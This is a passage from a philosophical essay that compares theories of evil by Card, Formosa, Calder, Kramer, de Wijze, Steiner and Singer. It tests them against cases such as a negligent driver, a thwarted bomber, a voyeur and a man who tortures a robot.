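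Kekes later added that evil must cause excessive harm, meaning more than the evildoer needs to achieve his goal. Formosa replies that if someone's goal is to destroy all of humanity by any available means, then nothing he does in pursuit of it is excessive by this standard. The threshold for evil should depend on the victims' losses, whatever the wrongdoer's plans.

Formosa starts from Kekes's idea of agency and raises the threshold for harm. In his 2008 article he required the harm to be "life-wrecking" or life-ending. A life-wrecking harm undermines the minimum conditions of well-being for a reasonable length of time, so that the victim can no longer function as a full agent. He quotes the Holocaust survivor Jean Améry: "Whoever was tortured, stays tortured." A broken wrist falls well short of this threshold.

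Formosa dropped the word "life-wrecking" in 2013 because it suggested that victims' lives are completely ruined, which many victims would rightly deny. He now speaks of "very significant harms", which include any harm that ends a life or significantly impairs autonomy for a significant time. He uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, a person's ability to govern herself by moral principles and by her own idea of a good life. This takes concentration, memory, judgement, the ability to imagine alternatives, self-respect and self-esteem, all of which other people can damage.

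Formosa's evidence comes mainly from research on rape. He cites a 1992 finding that close to half of women who had been raped suffered from post-traumatic stress disorder. The diagnostic manual of the time required at least a month of symptoms such as flashbacks, numbness, avoidance and constant alertness. He also cites Gail Steketee and Edna Foa for the figure that about one rape victim in five attempts suicide. Formosa argues that symptoms like these can lead to a loss of autonomy in several ways. Poor concentration and depression make it harder to decide anything, and fear of going out alone closes off choices that other people take for granted. Damaged friendships also reduce autonomy, because it is hard to keep one's self-respect without people who show respect and love.

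The evidence makes it very plausible that rape does grave and lasting harm, but it fits the theory less well than Formosa suggests. He requires a harm that is "at least normally" very significant, and if only about half of victims meet the criteria for the disorder, the diagnosis alone can't establish what normally happens. So he relies on the broader claim that victims normally have some significant symptoms for a significant time. That is probably true, but it is uncomfortable to make the case depend on symptoms, because rape would remain a terrible thing to do to someone even if a pill reliably prevented the trauma. Formosa could answer that the rapist overrides his victim's autonomy during the attack, whatever happens afterwards, but then his argument depends less on the psychiatric evidence.

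Formosa and Card mostly agree in their verdicts, and each tends to do better where the other has trouble. Formosa can easily account for the slave whose owner feeds her well and never strikes her, because she cannot govern her own life. Card must point to the family ties that the owner can break. Card can more easily account for a tortured baby without mentioning autonomy, because severe pain and the loss of food or sleep are intolerable for a baby just as they are for an adult.

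Formosa deals with the problem about babies and animals by making loss of life or autonomy sufficient but not necessary for a very significant harm, and he allows that great cruelty to an infant may qualify in some other way. That gives the right answer, but it leaves him without a general account of what very significant harms have in common. Card's list of basics comes closer to providing one.

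### Small harms do not add up to torture

All these thresholds apply to each victim separately. Adding up the harm to everyone, and calling an act evil when the total is large enough, could count a website prank as evil. In Formosa's example, such a prank causes a billion mild annoyances, which on his figures add up to as much harm as a thousand tortures.

The problem comes from adding the harms together, and choosing different numbers would not fix it. Suppose the torture is a million times worse than he said, at −1,000,000,000,000. A prankster who takes the website down a thousand times then matches it, and if he does it once more, he has done worse than the torturer. As long as a mild annoyance has some fixed value and torture a finite one, enough annoyances will always outweigh the torture.

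Card's definition avoids the problem because it depends on whether anyone has lost the basics of a tolerable life. The torture victim has lost them, but none of the billion annoyed people has, and no one suffers all their annoyance together.

It does make sense to add up the small harms within one life. One insult does not make a life intolerable, but hundreds of insults, year after year, from people the victim cannot avoid, might well. *Feminist Ethics and Everyday Inequalities*, by Brennan, makes a related point against Card's advice to put evils first. Some of the inequalities that women face are trivial on their own, but together they form a framework of unequal treatment that shapes women's lives. Brennan argues that ending the inequalities is sometimes the best way to end the evils. This doesn't refute Card's definition, which can count the combined result as an evil if it is bad enough.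 But it makes her advice harder to follow, since a trivial inequality may be what keeps an evil going.

A separate threshold for each victim can also give an odd result. Imagine that someone, out of spite, permanently destroys the sense of taste of a million people. They can still eat, sleep, work and love one another, so arguably none of them has lost a basic necessity. Under Card's definition, no evil would then have occurred. Many people would disagree, and I suspect the number of victims influences them. Perhaps numbers matter for serious losses that fall just short of the threshold, but not for mild annoyances. Card could reply that people can barely have a decent life without taste, but her threshold would then look more flexible than it did.

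### Drivers, marriages and bystanders

The clearest test of whether Card's definition is too wide is the negligent driver, who loses his job, drives carelessly and kills a pedestrian. The death was foreseeable, he was to blame for it, and the pedestrian lost everything, so all three conditions hold.

Formosa's 2008 article gives a more detailed version. Dave hardly ever drinks. When he hears that his closest friend has suddenly died, he goes to a bar, gets very drunk and drives home. His swerving forces another car into a tree and kills a family of five, three of them children. The next day guilt and remorse overwhelm him. Formosa expects many of us to think that Dave did something very wrong but not evil. If so, harm and culpability are not enough to make an act evil, and something about Dave must matter as well.

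Card has a partial reply. She defines evils, which are harms, so she can call the five deaths an evil without calling Dave an evil man. She can add that he deserves much less blame than someone who ran the family off the road on purpose. This position is consistent, but it weakens the word "evil", which was supposed to mark the gravest wrongs. On Card's view the word covers many fatal accidents, and the theory of blame has to explain the difference between Dave and a murderer.

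Negligence can sometimes be evil, even if Dave's isn't. A factory owner who locks the fire exits to stop his workers taking breaks may not expect a fire, but if eighty of them burn to death, "evil" doesn't seem too strong a word for what he did. Formosa allows that extreme recklessness or negligence may qualify. Card was probably right to include some careless people, and wrong only to include all of them once the harm is great enough.

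Marriage and motherhood are stranger test cases for Card's definition. She holds that an institution is evil if its normal or correct operation foreseeably leads to intolerable harm, without justification or excuse. She argues that marriage meets this condition because of domestic violence. In her view, marriage gives people incentives to stay in broken relationships, makes leaving harder, gives abusers nearly unlimited access to their victims, and makes some abuse hard to detect or prove. She thinks motherhood, as an institution, similarly traps children with parents who abuse them. Card sees no justification, because we could replace both institutions with something safer. She suggests fixed-term contracts between partners, renewable by mutual consent, and sharing the work of raising children among more adults.

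The review of Card's first book objects that she leaves out most of what one would need to know to judge marriage. For much of the world, marriage is mainly a religious institution, and many believers would see her alternative as an attack on their freedom. She also doesn't examine the evidence on shared child-rearing, for instance from Israeli kibbutzim. These objections matter to the definition because Card's conclusion depends on marriage having no justification, and she can't show that without comparing it with the alternatives.

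Todd Calder thinks the definition itself is at fault. He holds that an institution is evil only if intolerable harm is an essential component of it. Genocide passes this test, but marriage does not, since many marriages involve no abuse. Most people want that result, but the test may exclude too much. If the rules of a particular system of orphanages left children alone with violent staff and punished anyone who complained, we might reasonably call that system evil, even though abuse is not essential to an orphanage. Card's question about how an institution normally operates seems better suited to that case. It would also have been a fair question about marriage in England before 1991, when husbands were still generally immune from prosecution for raping their wives.

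Card's inclusion of people who tolerate or maintain a harm causes another problem. Suppose a man keeps buying a brand of shirt after reading that its makers use forced labour. He knows that his money helps to maintain an intolerable harm, and he could buy other shirts. He has acted wrongly, but it would be strange to put him in the same class as the people who hold the workers captive. In *Evil and Feminist Ethics*, Calder (2022) argues that Card intends to distinguish evil action from complicity in evil but cannot, and that she therefore counts some merely wrongful acts as evil.

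Calder's solution is to add a condition about relationships, drawn from the feminist ethicists Nel Noddings and Eva Kittay. To do evil, a person must be close to the victim or to the victim's harm. The closeness can be social, physical or "agential". Agential closeness presumably means that the person's actions cause the harm fairly directly. Someone who is not close in any of these ways is at most complicit in evil. The man with the shirts has never met the workers, lives far away and contributes a few coins among millions, so he is complicit. The Texas neighbours were physically close to the women, so the condition allows that they did evil by ignoring the screams.

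The desk killer is the hard case for this proposal. He has no social tie to the people on his trains, and he may never go near the camp, so the question is whether drawing up the timetable makes him agentially close to their deaths. If it does, the proposal must explain why typing the timetable or repairing the engines doesn't. If it doesn't, he is merely complicit, and so, perhaps, are most of the people who organised the Holocaust. Calder may accept some of this, since complicity in genocide is itself terrible. But a commander who orders a massacre by telephone must count as close, so agential closeness has to include some people who are far from the killing and exclude others.

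Calder's condition does not exclude Dave either, because he was physically close to the family he killed with his driving. Requiring closeness removes distant contributors from Card's definition but leaves in careless ones who are nearby.

### Can an intolerable harm be excusable?

The review of Card's second book raises a more basic worry about her two conditions. One of her explanations is that an intolerable harm is one "that we think no one should have to suffer". The reviewer asks whether anyone could have an excuse for causing such a harm. If not, "inexcusable" adds nothing to "intolerable".

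Card discusses captors who enslave prisoners of war when the alternative is to kill them. She describes such choices as tolerating an evil, excusably or justifiably. The reviewer finds it odd to speak of tolerating the intolerable, and argues that if the captors enslave the prisoners because it is better than killing them, they have a good, though tragic, excuse. The enslavement is then excusable, so on Card's definition it is not an evil. If we still insist that it is an evil, then intolerable harm is enough by itself, and the definition does not need to require inexcusability.

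Card's defenders can question whether the captors have such a good excuse. Armies that say they must either kill or enslave their prisoners can usually release them instead, or hold and feed them until the war ends. A captor who rules out these options because they are expensive has not shown that he had no choice. The case is a real dilemma only if something, such as a famine, rules out everything else. Even then, the excuse covers only the first decision, not keeping the prisoners as slaves after the famine ends or selling their children.

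Goldberg's doctoral dissertation defends the more radical view that a person can bring about evil, and be morally responsible for it, even while following the morally best course open to her. On this view, the captors who choose slavery over slaughter do evil although they could have done nothing better. This keeps the idea that people did something terrible to the prisoners. But Card could not adopt the view without giving up her second condition, since a person who took the best available course seems to have as good an excuse as anyone could.

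A harm can be intolerable in Card's sense without being inexcusable, so the claim that her two conditions amount to one is too strong. Before anaesthetics, a surgeon who amputated a soldier's shattered leg caused pain as bad as that of many tortures, but had an excellent reason. A chemist who unknowingly sells poisoned medicine after making every reasonable check may kill a child, but has a complete excuse.

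The reviewer's best example is the Bengal famine of 1943. The writer Madhusree Mukerjee blames it on Winston Churchill's contempt for Indians, and the reviewer agrees that this would make it indisputably evil. The journalist Joseph Lelyveld explains it by a "collision of disasters" in wartime. The reviewer doubts that we can say no one should have to suffer the effects of such a collision, and concludes that we may need to know the reasons for a harm before we can call it intolerable. This follows only if "intolerable" includes a judgement about what people *should* have to suffer. If it means the loss of the basics, as in Card's first book, then the famine was intolerable for the people who starved, whether Mukerjee or Lelyveld is right about its causes, and their dispute is about whether anyone had an excuse.

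## Evil acts that do little or no harm

Card, Kekes and Formosa set different thresholds for harm, but all three think that evil acts involve grave harm, and according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry most writers on the subject agree. They usually say that an evil act must cause or allow grave harm to at least one victim. This requires both that the harm occur and that the wrongdoer play some part in it. Someone who gave up both requirements could still hold that an evil act must involve grave harm in some way, perhaps only as the wrongdoer's aim.

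Critics offer a different kind of counterexample to each premise. A bomb that the police disarm harms no one, and a voyeur who secretly enjoys a stranger's agony plays no part in causing it. Defenders of "small-scale evil" go furthest. They think some acts are evil even though nobody suffers grave harm and the wrongdoer neither intends nor risks any.

### The disarmed bomb

Suppose a man plants a bomb in a room where people are gathered, and the police disarm it without anyone in the room ever finding out. He did everything a successful bomber does, and he failed only because the police were skilled. His act still seems evil. The philosopher Luke Russell agrees, and in *Being Evil* (2020) he describes failed attempts to do extreme harm as "just as worthy of condemnation" as many successful ones.

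Crofts (2022), in a review of *Being Evil*, compares Russell's treatment of failed attempts with Australian criminal law, which sets equal penalties for attempted and completed crimes as long as the accused went beyond mere preparation. Crofts objects that Russell starts by defining evil through extreme harm and ends up looking at the wrongdoer's state of mind. This is only half right, because harm still matters on Russell's view even when it doesn't happen. If an attempt to steal an umbrella and an attempt to blow up a room both fail, neither does any harm, but the second is much worse because of the harm it would have done.

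According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, Calder defends the stricter requirement. He thinks that a failed attempt seems evil only because it is a sign of the agent's evil character, and that the act itself is not evil. Formosa took a similar view in *A Conception of Evil*. If Jones always succeeds in his evil plans and Smith always fails in his because of events beyond his control, their characters are equally bad, but only Jones does evil. This fits the remark in Scarre's *Evil Collectives* (2012) that a terrorist group whose attack fails may be no less evil than a luckier group that succeeds. Scarre's judgement is about the group, so Calder could accept it without calling the failed attack evil.

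Formosa's 2008 article reserves the term "evil person" for people who repeatedly do evil or intend to do it. On that account, a man who plants one bomb that fails to go off has not done evil and is not an evil person either, so the word "evil" doesn't apply to him at all. Calder could say that one attempt can reveal a lasting disposition, but it doesn't always. Someone might plant a bomb in the worst week of his life and never want to hurt anybody again. If the bomb had gone off, people would have called his act evil without asking about the rest of his character, and they seem entitled to judge the failed attempt the same way.

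Calder's reply does preserve the idea that results matter. Killing thirty people is worse than trying and failing to kill them, at least for the victims. But a definition of evil can include attempts and still recognize this difference, since some evil acts can be worse than others. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer treats recklessness in this way. If two people recklessly expose others to the same terrible danger and, through bad luck, only one of them causes harm, Kramer thinks that both do evil, but that the one who causes harm may do a greater evil.

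### The voyeur and the idea of a connection

The person the hidden voyeur watches suffers grave harm. If the voyeur's secret enjoyment of that harm is evil, then someone can do evil without causing or allowing the harm.

Some definitions come close to covering the voyeur. Card includes people who culpably tolerate a harm, and Formosa's 2008 theory includes a voyeur who is partly responsible for what he observes. But both apply only if the voyeur should have done something for the victim. If a locked gate keeps him from the victim and he has no telephone, he isn't at all responsible for the suffering, and we can condemn only his delight.

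Kramer's answer, in *The Ethics of Capital Punishment* (2011), is to loosen the requirement. He thinks that evil conduct always comes from "sadistic malice or heartlessness or extreme recklessness", and that this must have a connection to severe harm. The connection need not be causal. It can hold when an attempt fails, when the harm would have happened anyway, and when the organisers of an atrocity leave the killing to others. It also holds, Kramer believes, between the voyeur and the torture that he gloats over. Russell's version is more explicit. In a 2014 book he counts an act as appropriately connected to a significant harm if it satisfies any one of these conditions:

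- The agent culpably produces the harm or intends to produce it.
- The act foreseeably would have produced the harm if it had succeeded or had its typical effects.
- The act is "an appreciation of such harm".

The first two conditions both concern what the agent brings about, tries to bring about or might well have brought about. The last does not. It seems to be on the list to include the voyeur, and it doesn't explain why enjoying a harm should count for as much as doing it. Russell could fairly reply that a person can favor a terrible harm in several ways, and that relishing it is one of them, but "connection" then covers two rather different relations to the victim.

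De Wijze (2018), in *Small-Scale Evil*, argues that the voyeur's connection to the harm is too weak to matter. The victim's suffering is only a convenient background condition for the voyeur's pleasure, much like her happening to be nearby. De Wijze compares the voyeur with a sadist who sits alone and imagines horrible tortures. The sadist's pleasure has no link to any real victim, except perhaps that he borrows details from past atrocities, yet de Wijze still thinks it evil on a small scale. He concludes that the voyeur's conduct is evil because of the gloating, not because of any connection to harm.

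The comparison with a background condition isn't convincing. The victim's being nearby merely lets the voyeur watch, whereas her suffering is what he enjoys. If she turned out to be an actress, he would presumably be disappointed. The solitary sadist is also a poor test case, because fewer people will share de Wijze's verdict on him. Formosa, writing about a different case, points out that many of us have vile fantasies in our meanest moments and never act on them. Russell does need to be careful, however, because the definition in *Being Evil* allows a connection to a merely *possible* extreme harm, which it must do to cover failed attempts. If enjoying a possible harm were also enough, the daydreamer would count, and perhaps so would some fans of horror films.

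Kramer also argues that the voyeur does harm his victim. By using her agony for his amusement, the voyeur reduces her to a plaything, which violates her dignity even if she never knows. Kramer thinks this would harm her even if she were already dead. De Wijze notes that Kramer does not call this harm severe, and it would be odd if he did. Being the unknowing object of someone's pleasure may wrong a person, but it is nothing like being tortured. So the violation of dignity cannot meet a requirement of grave harm, and Kramer has to rely on the voyeur's connection to the torture to meet it.

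De Wijze then suggests that Kramer contradicts himself by calling the voyeur's conduct a low-grade evil. He asks how it can be low-grade if it has the required connection to severe harm. But a person can have a slight connection to a very great harm. A man who holds a torturer's coat, for example, is involved in the torture, but only slightly.

Calder's reply is more attractive for the voyeur than for the bomber, who did something that could have killed a roomful of people. The voyeur only stood there and felt something, and we might reasonably say that his reaction shows what sort of person he is without making his watching an evil act. A person can then be evil without ever doing evil, which some philosophers find hard to accept, but this seems a smaller problem than stretching "harm" to include being watched.

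### Bullies, crutches and a desecrated scroll

Eve Garrard and Adam Morton both hold that an act can be evil without killing anyone or causing major suffering. Garrard's examples include a schoolyard bully and a tyrannical state that shoots a boy and then charges his parents for the bullet. Morton's example is a lecturer who can't answer a student's question and saves face by telling her that her question shows how little she understands and asking whether anybody has an intelligent one.

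Kramer has answered all of these. He denies that the lecturer does evil, since the put-down is cruel and dishonest but lacks the "grotesque perversity of evil". Even de Wijze finds Garrard's and Morton's examples problematic. De Wijze suggests that Kramer would presumably change his mind if the lecturer were heartless enough, but it isn't obvious that Kramer should, even if he would. A lecturer who spent all week looking forward to humiliating the student would be a nastier man, but the harm to her would still be minor.

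Kramer replies that the bully does cause serious harm. This is often true, since years of torment can leave a child frightened and friendless well into adulthood. But his reply doesn't cover the case in which the boy is miserable for a while and recovers. If a bad term at school also counts as grave harm, many ordinary cruelties, such as a spiteful divorce, will have to count as evil too. It is better to call bullying evil when it does lasting damage or seriously risks it, and otherwise only cruel.

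Kramer agrees with Garrard that it is evil to charge the parents for the bullet, but he thinks it is evil because their son was killed. If the shot had missed, he says, the bill would be "wrongful and cavalier" but not evil. But de Wijze thinks the state would still be using the parents' love for their son to show that it can do as it likes with them, and he calls that a small-scale evil even if the parents know the boy is safe.

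Kramer has the better argument here. The parents could hardly open such a bill without wondering whether the next shot would hit. The demand is sinister because the people who sent it are willing to shoot children, which connects it to grave harm, though in the future. If that threat were gone, because the state had disarmed its police and a clerk was merely working through a backlog of invoices, the bill would be grotesque but hardly evil. In the original case, the parents have just lost their son, and making them pay for his killing might itself do them grave harm.

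In Scarre's example, an attacker knocks away a disabled old man's crutches. Formosa suggested that such an attack normally does grave harm, because it will "often" lead to results such as broken bones. But what happens often may not be what normally happens, and we would want to know how many such falls end in a fracture. The answer also depends on how we describe the act. Knocking people over does not normally do grave harm, knocking over frail old people may, and knocking over this particular old man, who is strong and sturdy in Formosa's retelling, probably doesn't. It is more natural to say that the attacker took a serious risk of badly injuring the man.

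The reply that a seemingly low-harm evil act does grave harm after all works best for De Wijze's example of a Nazi who forces a religious Jew to spit or urinate on the Torah. In his 2008 article, Formosa accepts that the act is evil and argues that the harm is life-wrecking, because it attacks the man's self-respect and his relationship with his God. He quotes Susan Anderson's observation that mental anguish "can involve as much suffering as physical torture". This is plausible about a believer whom armed men force to defile what he holds most sacred, and who has every reason to think they will kill him or his family next. Some victims might recover their peace of mind, trusting that God does not blame people for what they do under threat of death, but even they would have gone through something dreadful. The example therefore shows that grave harm need not be physical, which Card and Formosa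 both accept, but it is a weak argument against requiring grave harm.

### A stew and a robot

De Wijze accepts that a defender of small-scale evil needs better examples, and he invents two to which the usual replies do not apply.

In one example, an undertaker named Fred prepares the body of Tim, who left secret instructions for Fred to cook parts of him in a stew and serve it at the funeral reception. Fred does so with ghoulish delight, and the mourners eat the stew and never learn what was in it. Tim wanted this, so Fred doesn't violate his rights. The mourners suffer no injury or distress. De Wijze thinks Fred's conduct is still evil because he takes malicious pleasure in tricking them.

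Disgust may explain why the story seems evil. Cannibalism disgusts people even when no one does wrong, as when shipwrecked sailors eat their dead. If Fred had secretly served the mourners horse meat and enjoyed the trick just as much, few would call him evil, though his pleasure in deceiving them would be just as malicious. Fred's act is also riskier than de Wijze suggests, because the mourners could find out, and a widow would then learn that she had eaten her husband. If his conduct does seem evil, it could be because he exposed grieving people to that risk.

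The second example is more clearly harmless. Bert keeps a robot called Sam in a secret dungeon and tortures it to "death". Sam screams and bleeds like a human but has no feelings or consciousness. Bert owns Sam, knows that it is a machine, and sets no bad example because nobody sees him. He gets enormous pleasure from pretending that Sam is a real and helpless person, and he would torture real people if he weren't afraid of getting caught.

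De Wijze expects Kramer to deny that Bert does evil, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry recommends this reply. De Wijze objects that the denial conflicts with strong intuitions. Kramer could instead say that pretending to torture a person is a connection to grave harm, but then actors who pretend to torture someone would have the same connection.

Changing the details of the case can show what these intuitions are about. If Bert wrongly believed that Sam was a conscious human being, he would be trying and failing to torture someone. The case would then resemble the disarmed bomb, and a definition that includes failed attempts would include it. In a footnote that he owes to Garrard, de Wijze instead imagines a Bert who would never hurt a real person. His conscience forbids it, he is ashamed of what he does with the robot, and he gives in to the urge against his better judgement. De Wijze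 thinks that this Bert's pleasure might still be evil, but many people will find it only sad and creepy, and some might be relieved that he has a robot to use instead of a person. If so, what horrified us about the first Bert was mainly what he would do to people if he dared. That supports Calder's reply that Bert may be an evil man although torturing a robot is not an evil act.

De Wijze instead lets motive and intention decide whether an act is evil, and lets the amount of harm decide how great an evil it is. He acknowledges, for instance, that small-scale evils might not deserve punishment, even if we think very badly of the person. But most philosophers wanted a narrow sense of "evil" to pick out wrongs that call for the harshest condemnation and the most urgent prevention. An evil that we could reasonably leave unpunished, with no victim to protect, does not fit that purpose. De Wijze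 must also explain why malice makes Bert's hobby evil but does not make a malicious insult to a bus driver evil, which is one of Russell's examples of a nasty act too trivial to count. He can only point to how intense or perverse the pleasure is, so he needs a threshold for motives in place of the threshold for harm.

### Causing, intending, risking

None of the examples of small-scale evil is strong enough to overturn the view that evil is connected to grave harm. But the failed bomber does show that an evil act need not cause such harm. The alternatives are that an evildoer must intend grave harm, must risk it, or must do something that would normally cause it. Comparing the bomber, who means to kill people but kills nobody, with the negligent driver, who kills somebody without meaning to, helps distinguish these views.

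| Harm requirement | Failed bomber | Negligent driver |
|---|---|---|
| The act causes grave harm | Not met | Met |
| The agent intends grave harm | Met | Not met |
| The act risks grave harm | Met | Met |
| Acts of this kind would normally cause grave harm | Met | Not met |
| Someone suffers an injury of a kind that would normally be grave | Not met | Met |

The table has five rows because "would normally cause" is ambiguous. It could refer to what usually follows from an act of that kind. Planting bombs in crowded rooms usually kills people, but most careless drives end safely. It could also refer to whether the injury someone actually suffered is usually a grave one. The results are then reversed, because the pedestrian suffered a fatal injury and the people in the room suffered none.

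Formosa's official definition refers to others "suffering what would at least normally be a very significant harm", which is the second reading. He adopted it to cover the unusually resilient torture victim, and it gives the right result in that case. But it gives the wrong result for the bomber unless Formosa treats attempts separately. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry lists a later paper of his, from 2019, among the works that count a thwarted bombing as evil.

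The first reading gives the right result for the bomber, but it depends on statistics that seem irrelevant. In a city whose police find nine bombs in ten, planting a bomb would not normally hurt anybody, and it would be absurd if good police work made bombing less evil. Russell avoids this problem by asking what harm the act would foreseeably have caused if it had succeeded.

If "intends" means that the harm is the agent's goal, the definition excludes the desk killer, who wants a promotion, and the slaveholder, who wants his cotton picked. We can include them by also counting people who know what harm they will do, as Formosa does when he distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. This change still leaves out the factory owner who locks the fire exits and never thinks about a fire.

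The word "risks" covers all of these cases, since anyone who knows that he will do grave harm also risks it. Card's definition already uses the word. We can judge a risk by the facts or by what the agent had reason to believe, and we should use the second standard. If the police had secretly replaced the bomber's explosive with sand, he would have put no one in danger, but he would have had every reason to think he was doing so. Even this standard might miss a would-be poisoner who foolishly thinks that sugar is deadly, since he has no good reason to think so. To include him, the best wording is probably that an evildoer must either intend grave harm or culpably risk it.

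This wording includes the negligent driver, and also every careless driver who gets home without hitting anyone. That would be a serious flaw if risking grave harm were sufficient for evil. But if it is only one necessary condition among several, another condition, about the driver's motives or how reckless he was, can still exclude him. A definition that requires evil acts to cause grave harm excludes the bomber, and adding more conditions cannot make it include him.

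## Defining evil by motive or pleasure

A careless driver and a murderer can kill the same number of people. If only the murderer has done evil, the obvious explanation is that he wanted his victims dead. Several philosophers therefore define evil by what the wrongdoer wants, or by the pleasure he takes in getting it.

An ordinary motive can't by itself distinguish evil from lesser wrongs. In *A Conception of Evil*, Formosa compares two people who act from greed. One steals a small sum from a very rich man, and the other tortures hundreds of children so that their terrified parents will pay a ransom. Only the torturer does evil. The anthropologist David Pocock holds that normal motives such as greed or lust cannot explain truly evil actions, but greed seems to explain the torture well. Anyone who defines evil by motive must either find something besides greed in the torturer or explain how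 greed can be an evil motive in his case but only a shabby one in the thief's.

### Wrongs that the doer enjoys

Steiner (2002), in *Calibrating Evil*, defines evil acts as "wrong acts that are pleasurable for their doers". *Moral Saints, Moral Monsters, and the Mirror Thesis*, by Barry, sets out the comparison with heroism that leads him to this definition. Some right acts, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger, are more than merely permissible because they go beyond duty, and philosophers call them supererogatory. Evil acts, similarly, are more than merely forbidden. Steiner infers that evil acts are the "negative counterparts" of supererogatory ones, so we can find out what makes a wrong act evil by reversing whatever takes a right act beyond duty. He thinks supererogatory acts are right acts that are painful to perform, and reversing both parts gives wrong acts that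 are pleasant to perform.

Barry objects that this account excludes a firefighter who risks his life purely out of respect for the moral law and takes no pleasure in it. But this reverses the account, which requires pain, so the joyless firefighter fits it. The harder case for Steiner is someone who loves mountain rescue and sets out cheerfully on a night that may kill her, since she has clearly gone beyond her duty. Steiner could reply that the sacrifice is what matters, and that risking her life is a sacrifice even if she enjoys it. But the opposite of doing right at a sacrifice to oneself is doing wrong for personal gain, which would make every successful pickpocket evil. The comparison with heroism supports defining evil by pleasure only if heroism requires pain.

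Acts beyond duty can also be tiny. A man who hates washing up but does his neighbour's dishes after a party has done more than he had to. If evil is the reverse of such acts, there should be tiny evils too, and Steiner's definition includes them. By that definition, someone who tells a harmless lie and enjoys getting away with it has done evil. So have the many people who have happily annoyed their neighbours or stolen a chocolate bar, to use Barry's examples.

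Hazlett, in *Non-Moral Evil*, suggests amending the definition to require that the doer enjoy the act because it is wrong. This excludes the thief who simply likes chocolate, but probably not the pleased liar, since he enjoys getting away with something. It may also exclude the sadistic torturer, if he enjoys the screaming and never considers whether he is doing wrong.

Steiner could exclude the liar and the thief by requiring grave harm, but his definition would still wrongly leave some people out. Barry imagines that Dennis Rader, the American serial killer known as BTK for "bind, torture, kill", grew bored with his murders but carried on as ruthlessly as before. On Steiner's definition, the murders Rader enjoyed would be evil and the later ones merely wrong, even though the later victims suffered just as much.

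Archer (2016), in *Evil and moral detachment*, draws real counterexamples to Steiner's definition from Hannah Arendt's account of the Holocaust. Many of the killers felt an animal pity at the sight of physical suffering. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS, taught them to overcome it by pitying themselves, thinking about the horrible things they had to watch in the course of duty instead of the horrible things they did to people. By Steiner's definition, a killer who had to suppress his pity this way did no evil, while a colleague who enjoyed the same work did. Archer rightly finds this unacceptable.

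Pleasure seems to make many wrongs worse. Formosa thinks we are readier to call an act evil when the wrongdoer enjoys it, but also when the wrongdoer is coldly indifferent, and less ready when the wrongdoer is immediately sick with remorse. Pleasure can therefore reasonably count towards judging an act evil without being a condition that every evil act must meet.

### Singer's motive and his six grades

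Singer drops the pleasure requirement and defines an evil act as one that is horrendously wrong, causes immense suffering and comes from an evil motive. He explains an evil motive as the motive to do something horrendously wrong that causes immense suffering, so the definition isn't circular. Unlike the pleasure definition, it counts the bored murderer as evil but not the pleased liar.

Singer, however, treats "motive" and "intention" as interchangeable. Roughly, a person's intention is what he means to do, and his motive is why. A slaveholder who has a man whipped for picking too little cotton intends to cause pain, but his motive is money. The whipping can be evil if Singer means intention, but not if he means that the horrendous wrong must itself attract the wrongdoer. On the second reading, poisoning a rich aunt for her money can't be evil either.

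His list of the degrees of evil suggests the looser reading, because in it he ranks people who do something horrendously wrong by what they think of the act.

| Grade | The wrongdoer's attitude | Singer's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Knows the act is evil and does it because it is evil | Pure or malignant evil |
| (b) | Knows it is evil and doesn't care | Ruthless evil |
| (c) | Would call it evil if he or his own people suffered it, but not when others do | Fanatical evil |
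| (d) | Knows it is evil but does it for some other reason, such as his own convenience | Egoistic evil |
| (e) | Knows it is bad but does it for a greater good, after weighing everything fairly and fully | Not evil |
| (f) | Judges it to be good | Not evil |

The slaveholder belongs in grade (d) if he knows that slavery is evil. Many slaveholders persuaded themselves that it wasn't, and some thought it was kind. They may belong in grade (f), which Singer excludes because he wants to call only clear cases evil.

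This is an odd reason for excluding grade (f), since it could also rule out some of his clearest cases, including the Holocaust. Elsewhere in the same paper he associates evil with ideologues who would exterminate whole peoples for the sake of racial purity or a classless society. Such people often think they are doing good. Formosa supposes that Hitler had rationalised his hatred into an ideology and sincerely believed the genocide was right. Formosa still calls Hitler's acts evil, though he grants that we judge people more harshly when they know that what they are doing is evil.

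Singer can answer that nearly all of them belong in grade (c), because they would have called gassing Germans evil. But then they count as evil only because of their double standard. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi so consistent that he would agree to his own extermination if he turned out to be Jewish. This man belongs in grade (f), so on Singer's scheme he does no evil. It is hard to believe that being more thoroughly fanatical could clear him.

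Singer could repair his list by giving grade (f) the same requirement as grade (e). Grade (e) excuses only people who have weighed the matter fairly and fully, but grade (f) excuses anyone who judges the act good, however he came to think so. With the requirement in both grades, the list could excuse a doctor who makes a tragic but reasonable mistake and still condemn the sincere ideologue, since nobody who weighs things fairly concludes that a whole people must die. Singer's own definition of an evil motive supports this change, because it includes cases where the agent knows, believes "or has reason to believe" that the act is horrendously wrong. The sincere ideologue has reason to believe this, so his motive is evil by the definition even though the list excuses him.

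Recklessness is a harder case for Singer's account. He denies that anyone can do evil through thoughtlessness, yet he ends his paper with the 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory in New York, where workers died behind locked doors. He cites locking them in as an evil that comes from greed. Presumably the employers didn't want a fire, and they may never have thought about one. Most people will find this example more convincing than Singer's denial, and if they are right, a person can do evil without aiming at anyone's suffering.

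### Doing wrong because it is wrong

The worst grade on Singer's list has a long history. Augustine, the fourth-century bishop, writes in his *Confessions* that he and his friends stole pears and that their "only pleasure in doing it was that it was forbidden". In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's Satan says, "Evil, be thou my good". Singer takes Satan to mean that evil will be his aim, since deciding to pursue evil can hardly make it good.

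Kant thought that only a devil could have such an aim, because human beings act either from the moral law or from self-love. An older tradition, which Singer traces back to Socrates, holds that anyone who acts must see some good in what they do.

Singer answers in stages. People often want things that they judge to be bad, such as cigarettes when they are trying to quit. They can also do evil knowing that it is evil, and here Singer cites Felix Adler, the founder of the Ethical Culture movement, whose examples include the Spanish extermination of the Caribbean Indians. Finally, Singer considers doing evil because it is evil. If benevolence is willing good for its own sake, he sees no contradiction in a malevolence that wills what is bad for its own sake. He adds that a self-contradictory character would be impossible in literature too, so it is no objection that Iago is only a character in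 a play. Against Kant, he says that someone with such a will would be a demon and not a *decent* human being. He treats "demon" as a moral judgement that a biological human can deserve.

He draws here on a 1985 article by the philosopher Stanley Benn. Benn concedes that aiming at something means desiring it in a weak sense, but denies that we must therefore think it desirable. His malignant person sees that someone else's suffering is an evil and rejoices in it for that reason.

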